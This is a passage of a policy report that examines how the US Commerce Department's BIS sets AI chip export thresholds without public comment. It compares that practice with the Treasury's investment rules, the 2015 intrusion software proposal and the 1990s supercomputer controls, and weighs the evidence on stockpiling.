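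Senator Andy Kim told the same committee that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim was summarising a closed interview, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes something narrower, involving a draft of the conditions for H200 licences. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* cites sources who said Teter spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

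The public learned more about who influenced the H200 conditions from this questioning than from the rule. But the questioning happened only because of a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, more than ten months after the rule took effect. Lawmakers also spent much of their time on Nvidia's conduct. According to *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks concluded from the interviews that Nvidia had no real person in charge of export compliance. Meeks is due to take over the House committee in January 2027 and will then be able to decide whether it asks BIS equally detailed questions about thresholds.

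### Bills that would give Congress a say

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill.

Supporters of tighter controls had more success in 2026. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks had added his AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's annual defence bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) described it as one of three export control measures that lawmakers wanted in the bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders and the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had agreed by 3 December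 to include all three. The measures were not yet law on 4 December.

For at least 18 months, AI OVERWATCH would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Had it been law, the 21 approvals for H200s and similar chips would have come before Congress while it could still block them.

Blocking a licence would still be difficult. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President, who can veto it. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales for decades and has never blocked one this way, though presidents have sometimes changed a sale under threat of a vote. A 30-day window would probably work the same way, giving members information and some bargaining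 power.

The Blackwell ban would be a stronger check, because BIS could not relax it overnight with a final rule. But Congress does not have to take technical comments on a threshold either. Faisal reported that negotiators softened another of the three measures, a restriction on servicing chipmaking equipment. A company with lobbyists in Washington can influence such negotiations much more easily than an independent engineer.

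### Review by the White House

OIRA reviews significant rules under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not affect the order, because the order is the President's own instruction to agencies. The order excludes foreign affairs rules, but that exclusion probably does not cover chip controls, since most of the buyers are civilian.

For a significant rule, the agency must explain why the rule is necessary and assess its costs and benefits. If the rule's annual economic effect reaches a set threshold, the agency must also quantify those costs and benefits where it can and compare the rule with reasonable alternatives. The usual threshold is $100 million. President Biden raised it to $200 million in April 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in January 2025. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule. After publication,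 the agency is supposed to release its assessment and identify the changes OIRA asked for.

If BIS followed these steps fully, a chipmaker could read why officials chose 4,800 rather than 6,000 and what each would cost. None of the main chip rules appears to have included such an analysis, even when BIS accepted that the rule was significant. BIS is able to produce one, since it published an economic analysis with its 2025 rule on Chinese technology in connected cars, a rule issued under a different law.

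Nobody outside the government can enforce the order, because its terms create no rights that a person can use in court. Enforcement is left to OIRA, which is part of the same White House that may want the rule. This conflict was especially clear in November 2026, when the National Security Council helped write the rule on remote access.

The White House can still improve a draft by showing it to other departments. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* found that the Office of Management and Budget, which includes OIRA, reviewed all three of the main rules from October 2022 and October 2023 and sent them to six departments for review, including Energy, Justice and the Treasury. The White House was therefore involved in the 2022 rule even though BIS claimed it was not significant. That claim mainly meant that BIS did not have to produce an economic assessment.

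Outsiders can ask OIRA for a meeting while it is reviewing a rule. OIRA lists the rules under review and publishes a log of these meetings, with attendees' names and any documents they handed over. A company can use a meeting to argue for a different threshold before it becomes law, though usually without seeing the draft. In February 2026, BIS sent OIRA its rule to rescind the Diffusion Rule. Companies had only a few weeks to ask for a meeting before BIS withdrew it.

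The log covers contacts with OIRA but not with the agency writing the rule, so Teter's discussions with BIS about the H200 conditions did not have to appear in it.

### The technical advisory committees

BIS's technical advisory committees give some companies a chance to comment before a chip rule comes out. Members generally need security clearances, which allow BIS to discuss classified reasons for a rule with them. The committees must announce their meetings and normally let the public attend, but they can close sessions on classified or other sensitive export control matters.

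BIS officials told GAO that they had consulted the Information Systems committee, which covers chips and computers, before publishing each of the three rules. They said this helped them look for ways to limit market disruption. Yet companies complained that BIS had not consulted industry adequately before October 2022. Both accounts are plausible, because a committee has room for only a few companies, and its members cannot repeat what they hear in a closed session.

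The committees can advise BIS but cannot delay a rule or require BIS to explain why it rejected their advice. Their expertise also comes with a conflict of interest. An engineer at a chipmaker is well placed to spot an ambiguous formula, but also knows which limit would leave the employer's next product just outside the control. Competitors could read and challenge that engineer's advice in an ordinary comment period, but not when the committee meets in a closed session they can't attend.

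### GAO's 2024 report

GAO studied the chip rules at the request of Senators Chuck Schumer, Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney, and published the study on 2 December 2024. Over about ten months, its auditors interviewed officials from seven departments, representatives of four chip companies and two industry associations, and one outside lawyer. They also sorted 145 public comments by the problems companies had reported.

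They found ten kinds of problem. One was complexity, and one complaint was that two engineers could interpret the same part of a rule "in two completely different ways". Another was time, because companies had to comply before they could study the rules or warn BIS about unintended consequences. Some stopped exporting until they understood what the rules allowed. A company with a factory in China struggled to make sure its suppliers knew what they could still ship.

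GAO also recorded BIS's responses, such as simplifying the performance calculation and publishing answers to common questions. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought BIS had improved, but suggested that BIS go back to proposing rules first. BIS officials replied that they might continue to use interim final rules, which let them act on security concerns while collecting comments.

The report also shows that BIS officials began work on the first rule in spring 2022, after receiving information from the National Security Council that January, and drew on comments BIS had collected on emerging technologies in 2018. They spent several months drafting the rule before October, so a 30-day comment period might have fit into the schedule, although it would not have stopped buyers from stockpiling equipment.

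GAO used BIS's own summaries of the 145 comments, so it might not have noticed if BIS had left out or misunderstood an objection. Its seven private-sector interviews were too few to show how common each problem was. GAO made no recommendations and did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that senators had asked it to study their effectiveness. It also did not examine why BIS chose 4,800 or 5.92 as thresholds, though its reports on computer controls around 2000 had looked at the government's reasons for particular thresholds.

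GAO could go further in another study because it has a legal right to agency records, including confidential licence files, and can sue an agency that withholds them. But an agency can ignore its recommendations. A separate GAO review has looked at BIS's resources, workforce planning and licensing, which affect how well BIS can run the controls but do not explain how it chose the thresholds.

### Changji Esquel and the limits of court review

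Because ECRA removes APA review, a company cannot ask a judge to decide whether a chip threshold is arbitrary. It can still argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave it. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) explained for the D.C. Circuit why such a claim rarely succeeds.

Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department accused it of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which cut it off from most American exports. Changji denied the accusation and asked for a court order suspending the listing. To win, it had to show that:

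- Congress had ruled out court review only by implication, not expressly;
- it had no other way to get its claim reviewed; and
- the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory".

The court decided the case on the last of these. Changji argued that ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to list foreign companies that pose security threats, such as those involving weapons or terrorism, and that this provision does not mention human rights. The court replied that another provision lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, whose stated purposes include protecting human rights. Nothing in ECRA clearly prohibited the listing, so Changji lost. The judges added that they owed the government extra deference because the case involved foreign policy and national security.

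Changji had also argued for an easier test because Congress had removed only APA review, not every kind of court review. The D.C. Circuit had rejected that argument 11 days earlier in an opinion by Judge Millett (2022), in a case FedEx brought over its liability for customers' illegal exports. Under that decision, a company has to show more than an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts.

A challenge to the 12 million TPP threshold would almost certainly fail this test. ECRA does not specify where BIS must set a threshold, so BIS would not violate a clear prohibition even if it miscalculated the number. The court also doubted that a company could use an ultra vires claim to make Commerce follow its own regulations. A chipmaker might therefore have no remedy if BIS approved a competitor's H200 sales without applying the conditions in its own rule.

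The 15% share of H20 revenue would have been easier to challenge in court, because ECRA's ban on licence fees is the kind of specific prohibition the test requires. But anyone who sued would also have had to show an injury that gave them the right to sue.

*BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) argues that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision against deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes should prompt a rethink of how BIS uses the term "national security". The decision could make judges less willing to accept broad readings of ECRA. But the Supreme Court based it on the APA's judicial review section, which does not apply to BIS's export controls. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court confirmed that ultra vires claims are very narrow. BIS's position in court therefore seems about as strong as it was in 2022.

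### Xiaomi's case against the Defense Department

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, fared much better in 2021 because it could sue under the APA. That January, the Defense Department put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, as well as an award the Chinese government had given the company's founder.

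In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., suspended the restrictions on Xiaomi. He found that the department had not properly explained its decision and that its evidence did not support the link to the military. Many companies invest in 5G and AI for commercial reasons. In May, the department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list.

The two cases involved different lists and different accusations. But Changji also said that the government had no specific facts behind its decision. Under ECRA, the judges in Changji's case did not have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, which was the main issue in Xiaomi's case.

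A company that can get APA review may still lose. In 2025 the same district court upheld the Pentagon's decisions to put the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai on a newer version of its list. The judges accepted security judgments that the department supported with enough evidence. If the APA applied to chip thresholds, BIS would probably win many cases too, but it would have to show a court how it arrived at its numbers.

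### Constitutional claims

ECRA does not mention constitutional claims, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing them. A company could therefore still argue that a chip control violates the Constitution.

A company could argue that BIS denied it due process. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered an order forcing a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects in Oregon for security reasons. It held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. But Ralls already owned the projects, while a company that wants to export a chip usually has no existing right to do so. Foreign companies without property or a presence in the United States generally cannot claim due process. Due process also protects people from individual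 decisions more than from general rules, so the argument would be stronger against a private letter than against a published threshold.

Free speech might be a stronger argument against controls on AI models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which people cannot read as they read code. The Diffusion Rule did not control published weights, so BIS avoided a dispute with developers who wanted to share their models publicly. A company that only wanted to send secret weights to its own data centre abroad would have had a weaker free speech claim.

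### Why chipmakers have not gone to court

No major chipmaker appears to have sued over any of the thresholds, including Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 letter. One reason is that a suit would be unlikely to succeed. Nvidia also needs BIS to approve its licences, and it persuaded the administration to change its position on the H20 within about three months.

A company could also get a judge to interpret a rule by breaking it and defending itself in a criminal case. The court might have to decide what BIS means by "linked" data centres, and could acquit the company if the rule was too vague to give fair warning. But few executives would take that risk, because a wilful violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

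## Cases where security agencies consulted before setting a technical threshold

Security agencies have sometimes published a technical threshold before enforcing it, with mixed results. The Treasury asked for comments twice before it restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. BIS proposed a control on hacking tools in 2015 and a reporting rule for AI developers in 2024. Presidents did not have to consult the public on supercomputer thresholds, but from late 1997 they had to give Congress a written justification for raising the main one.

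### The Treasury's limits on investment in Chinese AI

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The concern was that American investors bring contacts, management help and prestige as well as money. The order required the Treasury to take public comments before issuing the regulations. The Treasury published the final regulations in November 2024 as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*.

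The Treasury published an advance notice on the day of the order and received 60 comment letters. At that point it planned to define the restricted AI systems by their purpose, such as military use. Some commenters recommended also covering the most advanced models, defined by technical parameters. In June 2024 the U.S. Treasury took up the idea in a full proposal and offered several thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model:

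| Consequence for the American investor | Thresholds proposed | Threshold adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Must notify the Treasury | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |
| May not invest | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25 |
| May not invest (models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA) | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |

The proposal drew more than 40 letters. Several commenters wanted the ban to start at 10^26, the loosest option, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25 operations, but the Treasury set the ban at 10^25. No commenter stated a preference among the three options for the notification threshold, although one wanted investment restrictions in general to start at 10^26 and others asked for a clear rationale.

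The U.S. Treasury said that a threshold of 10^23 would cover the smaller end of the large models released so far, and that it had considered how many known Chinese models would exceed it. For the ban, it compared the number, nature and origin of existing models at each level from 10^23 to 10^26. This is a better explanation than BIS gave for 4,800 or 5.92, because a reader can follow the method. But the Treasury did not publish its counts, writing only that the thresholds for the ban covered "a number of models" from a country of concern, so an outsider would have to redo the count with public estimates.

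The Treasury banned investment in companies that design chips meeting performance limits BIS had already set, and it did not reconsider those limits in the same way. The Treasury's rule went through two rounds of public comment, but part of it relied on limits that BIS had set without prior comment.

### What the comments changed

Most of the changes concerned the rule's wording. In its proposal, the Treasury listed features after the words "mass-surveillance end use", including image recognition and location tracking. Commenters worried that any AI system with one of these features would count as a surveillance system, including many ordinary products. The Treasury reworded the passage to clarify that these were only examples of features that could contribute to surveillance.

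It also added an exception for companies that adapt someone else's model purely for internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese bank that fine-tunes an existing model to protect its own network would not become off limits to American investors for that reason alone.

The Treasury turned down other requests and usually explained why. It refused to exempt medical and automotive robots from the notification requirement because it wanted to see investments in technology that also has military uses. It refused to publish a list of restricted companies because the list would quickly go out of date and companies could restructure to stay off it. When a commenter suggested a threshold for computing clusters, the Treasury said it needed more time and analysis and would consider one in a later update.

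The process took almost 17 months, from August 2023 until the rule took effect on 2 January 2025, which gave investors time to close deals. The Treasury had partly anticipated this. Its proposal exempted money that investors had already promised to a fund, but only if they had promised it before 9 August 2023, the day of the President's order, so nobody could gain by rushing into a fund after hearing the news.

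Commenters called this cut-off unfair, and the Treasury moved it to 2 January 2025. The change weakened the protection against a rush, although a signed agreement to invest in a particular Chinese company still did not qualify. No published figures appear to show that a rush happened.

The threshold quickly became outdated despite the comments. A week before the rule took effect, DeepSeek released its V3 model, trained with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. That was above the notification threshold but below the threshold for the ban. An American fund could therefore have invested in one of China's strongest AI developers by notifying the Treasury, unless another part of the rule applied, such as the ban on military systems. V3 would have fallen even further below the 10^26 threshold that several commenters wanted.

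In June 2024 the Treasury asked whether the rule should account for models that need less computing power because their training data is better, or for techniques that improve a model's performance in other ways. In the final rule it kept a simple count of training operations and promised to monitor better measures.

### The 2025 investment law and the 2026 proposal

Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The Act changed nothing immediately, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), but it requires new Treasury regulations by March 2027. It allows the Treasury to issue or update its regulations "subject to public notice and comment", as quoted in Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025).

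The Secretary can set the technical parameters for five sectors, including AI and supercomputing. He can also add other technologies, but only after consulting congressional committees and taking public comments, according to the Treasury announcement reproduced in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

The Treasury proposed the new regulations on 22 October 2026. They would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The compute thresholds would then have no role in deciding which investments to ban. The thresholds took 17 months to set, and they will have lasted a little over two years if the Treasury adopts the proposal on time.

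A total ban avoids the DeepSeek problem but also covers companies that are much less worrying. Americans can normally invest in a Chinese start-up with a small model that recognises crop diseases without anyone having to notify the Treasury. Under the proposal, they could not invest in it unless an exception applied. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

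Investors can at least comment before the ban applies to them, and they have until 7 December 2026 to do so. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications of chip and AI investments under the current rule in roughly 21 months. That could mean that Americans made few such investments, or that some investors did not report them. The Treasury says it has also been watching for unreported investments.

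The Treasury was involved in two very different procedures that autumn. It gave investors 46 days to comment on the proposed ban. Twenty-five days after the Treasury published that proposal, BIS released the remote access rule, which took effect three days later. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Both rules restrict Chinese access to American resources for AI, and the targets of both could use a comment period to act before the restrictions took effect. The clearest difference is that the COINS Act requires prior comment, while ECRA does not.

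### BIS's proposal on reporting large training runs

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* that American companies report to it every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 operations. Four months later, BIS used the same threshold to control exports of model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued without first publishing a proposed rule.

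BIS asked for comments in September because it was using a different law. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* traces the proposal to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and survey industry for national defence, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under the Act from the APA's rulemaking sections, much as section 1762 of ECRA does for export controls, but it adds its own requirements. The agency must allow at least 30 days for comments and respond to them in writing when it publishes the final rule. In urgent cases it can issue a temporary rule first, as long as it explains the urgency and takes comments before making the rule final. Congress could use section 709 as a model for a security law that exempts rules from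 the APA but keeps public comment.

BIS also proposed requiring companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training and whose machines exchanged data at more than 300 gigabits per second. It asked for comments on these thresholds, the quarterly schedule and how it should store the sensitive information it collected.

The cluster threshold counted operations without adjusting for bit length, an ambiguity that exporters would have recognised from the October 2022 chip rule. A company would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at the chip's dense 16-bit rate, but only about 50,500 at its 8-bit rate. BIS had dealt with this problem for chips a year earlier by adopting TPP.

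Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally prefers lighter regulation of technology, objected to using computing power to decide which developers had to report (*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, 2024). Critics of the executive order had also argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for mobilising industry and did not allow the government to demand regular reports on commercial research.

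BIS never had to answer these arguments. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since then.

Taking comments did little harm to security while the order was in force. The order had set interim thresholds that applied until BIS replaced them, so the government could already ask the largest developers for information. The proposal also gave foreign competitors nothing to stockpile. A developer could have planned a training run just below 10^26 operations to avoid reporting it, but it would have learned the same threshold from a final rule issued without comment.

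The bigger drawback was that a new administration could leave the proposal unfinished, which it could not do with the AI Diffusion Rule. An official who expects to lose the next election therefore has a reason to issue rules without proposing them first, even when there is time to take comments.

### The intrusion software rule

BIS's 2015 proposal concerned a technical definition rather than a numerical threshold. It implemented a December 2013 decision by the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on common export control lists, to control tools for "intrusion software". Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) describes the target of these controls as the spyware that companies sell to governments for surveillance.

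Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement negotiate its control lists in private and then put them into their own laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) as a proposed rule on 20 May 2015 and took comments for two months, although it could have adopted the agreed text directly in a binding rule.

Under the definition, a program was intrusion software if it was designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and if it also did one of two things:

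- extracted or changed data; or
- altered the way another program ran so that the computer would follow outside instructions.

Members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Spyware fits this definition, but so does much of the code that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. A researcher in Texas who sent a German company a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw in its software might have been exporting controlled technology, and BIS proposed to require a licence for such exports to every country except Canada. If she needed a licence, the company would have stayed vulnerable while she waited for it. She might also have needed one to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in her own office, because US rules treat sharing controlled technology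 with a foreign national as an export.

Most of the nearly 300 comments were critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity Export Rule* called the burden on companies potentially prohibitive. Privacy International also thought the text lacked strong and clear protections for research, and urged security experts to submit comments. Its criticism is more persuasive than industry complaints alone because the organisation supported the control's purpose of restricting spyware.

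BIS decided not to finalise the proposal. It could not fully solve the main problem by rewriting the American rule, because the problem was in the international text. The United States went back to the other members in 2016 but did not get everything it wanted. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack.

BIS adopted the revised text in October 2021. It used an interim final rule this time, but gave the public 45 days to comment and set the rule to take effect after 90 days. The rule also created a licence exception for most legitimate cybersecurity exports. BIS postponed the effective date to March 2022 and issued a final rule that May. By contrast, it has not finalized the October 2022 chip rule.

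The control took effect almost seven years after BIS first proposed it. Meanwhile, American companies could export some intrusion tools without the licence it required, although BIS already controlled many of them as encryption products. It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. An earlier US rule would probably have had little effect on the best-known spyware sellers of the period, such as Italy's Hacking Team and Israel's NSO Group, because they were not American. Publicity itself cannot have done much damage, because anyone could read the international text from 2013.

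Other members adopted the original definition without waiting for the United States. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, because Japan's version of the rules was difficult to comply with. This was a small example of the damage American commenters had predicted. But security research continued in Europe and Japan, which suggests that the most alarming predictions depended on officials applying the text very literally.

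The US government consulted the public a year and a half after agreeing to the text abroad. If it had shown the definition to security researchers before December 2013, they could have pointed out the same problem when it was much easier to fix. BIS faces a similar difficulty when it negotiates chip controls with allies, because a comment period at the end leaves little room to change what governments have already promised each other.

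### How experts tried to find the right supercomputer threshold

In the 1990s the government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell faster computers to countries such as China and Russia. The thresholds quickly became outdated as ordinary computers improved. By 1999 Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a machine the government classed as a supercomputer.

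The Commerce and Defense departments paid outside specialists to study where the threshold should be. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grant Burkhart published the most influential study at Stanford University in 1995. They proposed finding two levels of performance:

1. The lower limit is the performance that foreign buyers can easily get anyway. A control below this level does not achieve much, because the buyer can go elsewhere or combine smaller machines.
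2. The upper limit is the lowest performance that an important military application needs. A threshold above this level lets buyers get computers that are good enough for the work the government wants to prevent.

A useful threshold has to be above the computing power buyers can easily get and below the amount needed to design a particular weapon. If buyers can easily get 5,000 MTOPS and designing the weapon takes 10,000, the government could reasonably choose 7,000. Once 12,000 MTOPS is widely available, no threshold can keep the weapon designer from getting enough computing power. Officials who use this method have to establish both figures, and critics can dispute either one. BIS has published neither estimate for the thresholds of 4,800 TPP, 21,000 TPP or 12 million TPP.

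The Clinton administration relied on the Stanford study when it relaxed its controls in late 1995. GAO (1998) reviewed that decision and found that the study gave too little evidence that the computers in question were beyond control and did not assess how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. The study's method was sound, but the government chose a threshold without good estimates of which computers could be controlled or which mattered militarily.

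### The reports that Congress required

In section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain performance level to countries such as China, so that officials could object. Before raising that level, the President had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold computers of that performance, all the militarily significant uses for them, and how those uses would affect national security.

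The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report. Computer companies complained that this was too long because computer performance doubled every couple of years, and in 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

The President could change the separate licence threshold without the wait. In August 2000 President Clinton raised it to 28,000 MTOPS "effective immediately", as GAO noted. Before leaving office he raised it again, to 85,000, up from 2,000 a few years earlier, according to The Register (2001).

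GAO reviewed several of the changes and criticised each justification:

| Change announced | New licence threshold for countries such as China | GAO's main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for others | Important terms undefined, foreign supply overstated |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | A limit on single machines did not stop buyers from linking several |
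| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Military uses not fully assessed |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Forecast of available computers had not come true |
| Early 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Did not fully address the three required subjects |

The July 1999 justification was that the computers were "widely available" and that their export was "uncontrollable". GAO told Congress that it could not assess the justification because neither term was clearly defined. It could still check part of the evidence. The government's own 1998 study had found that American companies and their foreign partners dominated the market for most of these computers, which contradicted the suggestion that buyers could easily find other suppliers. GAO concluded that the report did not fully meet the requirements of section 1211.

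The January 2001 report acknowledged that buyers could build powerful systems by linking smaller computers. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the report did not address all the important military uses at the new threshold or assess their effect on national security. The ability to link small machines weakens the case for controlling each one, but it does not show that the linked system is harmless. BIS faced a similar problem with AI chips when it added performance density to its test in 2023.

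In January 2002, President Bush's administration raised the threshold again, to 190,000 MTOPS, partly because it expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available soon. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO called for a more thorough analysis. It surveyed ten companies and found that only one had such a computer, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. Hewlett-Packard, the main backer of Itanium, had not yet released a computer with more than 16 of the processors.

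GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature, and said the administration had based its conclusions on inadequate information from the computer industry. Industry had access to the officials setting the threshold, but competitors and independent engineers had no formal chance to challenge its forecast before the decision. An ordinary comment period might have helped, since Hewlett-Packard's customers and rivals could easily have said how many processors its computers had.

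In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of 64-bit operations per second and adjust them for the type of processor:

performance = sum over all processors of (weight × 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. A computer with ten ordinary processors, each performing 0.2 trillion operations per second, scored 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6, just below the new threshold of 0.75. The measure probably suited scientific computing better than MTOPS did, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification still did not fully address what the law required.

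Over seven years, presidents repeatedly sent Congress justifications that GAO considered inadequate, and the thresholds rose anyway. Section 1211 gave Congress time to object but did not require its approval, and GAO could only criticise. Still, because the administration had to put its reasoning in writing, outsiders could test it, and GAO was able to show that the Itanium forecast was wrong. No one can test the 21,000 TPP limit on H200 sales in this way.

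### Which comparisons with chip controls hold

| Rule | Effect | Time from first notice to effect | What people could do with advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment | New restriction | About 17 months | Close deals early |
| AI reporting | New paperwork | Never took effect | Plan training runs below the threshold |
| Intrusion software | New restriction | Almost 7 years | Export tools early |
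| Supercomputers | Looser restriction | None for licences; 60 to 180 days for the notification level | Wait to buy until the threshold rose |

Agencies and Congress may have chosen consultation in these cases because they thought waiting was fairly safe, so the absence of an obvious disaster does not prove that BIS could safely have proposed the October 2022 chip threshold for comment first. None of the four cases involved a new restriction on hardware that Chinese companies badly wanted and could stockpile. The investment rule comes closest, but an A100 that reaches China before a ban can keep working for years, while a Chinese start-up that takes American money before a ban will often need another round, which the ban will cover.

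There is stronger evidence that comments help an agency find mistakes in a rule's scope. Security researchers showed that BIS's definition of intrusion software covered their defensive work, and investors pointed out that the surveillance list in the Treasury's proposal was ambiguous. Commenters found similar problems in the October 2022 chip rule, but companies had to operate under the rule with those problems for about a year.

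It is less clear that comments lead to better numbers. The Treasury offered three notification thresholds and nobody stated a preference among them, so BIS's failure to explain its 4,800 threshold may not be the only reason commenters said so little about it. Several commenters did ask for a particular number for the investment ban, but that number would have left more Chinese developers outside the ban. People with money at stake have good reasons to study a threshold closely, but they tend to argue for a looser one. The main benefit of asking for comments may be that an agency has to describe how it chose the number, as the Treasury partly did.

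The stockpiling argument is as weak for the supercomputer changes as for the H200 rule, because both relaxed a control. If section 1211's three questions had applied to the H200 rule, BIS would have had to say which comparable chips China could get elsewhere, what China's military could do with an H200 and how much those uses mattered. Judging by the supercomputer reports, BIS might have answered poorly, but GAO could have checked its answers.

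Consultation does not always slow an agency down. The Treasury held two rounds of comment and still set its compute thresholds in about half the time BIS took to set one for remote access after first asking the public about it. Politics and the difficulty of the problem probably delayed BIS more than procedure did.

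## Whether national security justifies setting AI thresholds without prior comment

The best argument for letting BIS skip public comment is that Chinese companies would use the comment period to buy whatever BIS was about to restrict. BIS can also argue that it negotiates with allies in private, relies on classified evidence and regulates products that change quickly. Critics answer that the resulting rules contain avoidable mistakes, favour companies with private access to officials, and are based on numbers that nobody outside the government can check.

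Sales figures suggest that BIS is right about stockpiling for some products. But BIS can prevent stockpiling by putting a restriction into force immediately, and still explain its thresholds and answer comments afterwards.

### Evidence of stockpiling

Nvidia's accounts provide the best estimate of how many more H20s China could have bought during a comment period. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before BIS's letter arrived on 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth in the remaining 18 days, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, or $88 million a day. At that rate, a 30-day comment period would have let another $2.6 billion of H20s into China. At about $13,000 each, that is roughly 200,000 chips, with the combined total processing performance (TPP) of 30,000 H100s.

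This estimate assumes buyers would have kept ordering at the normal rate. They would probably have tried to buy more, but Nvidia could have shipped only what it had in stock or could get made in time.

Chinese companies also stockpile without an official proposal. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. BIS tightened the controls in October, and they took effect for Nvidia's main products within a week. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of orders for 2024. Acting quickly seems to have worked, because most of the chips had not yet been delivered.

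BIS was less successful with high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it from Samsung ahead of American restrictions that BIS did not issue until December. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million memory stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors. Buyers had at least four months' warning from press reports, much longer than a typical comment period. A published proposal might still have increased the stockpiling, since buyers would have known exactly which memory to order.

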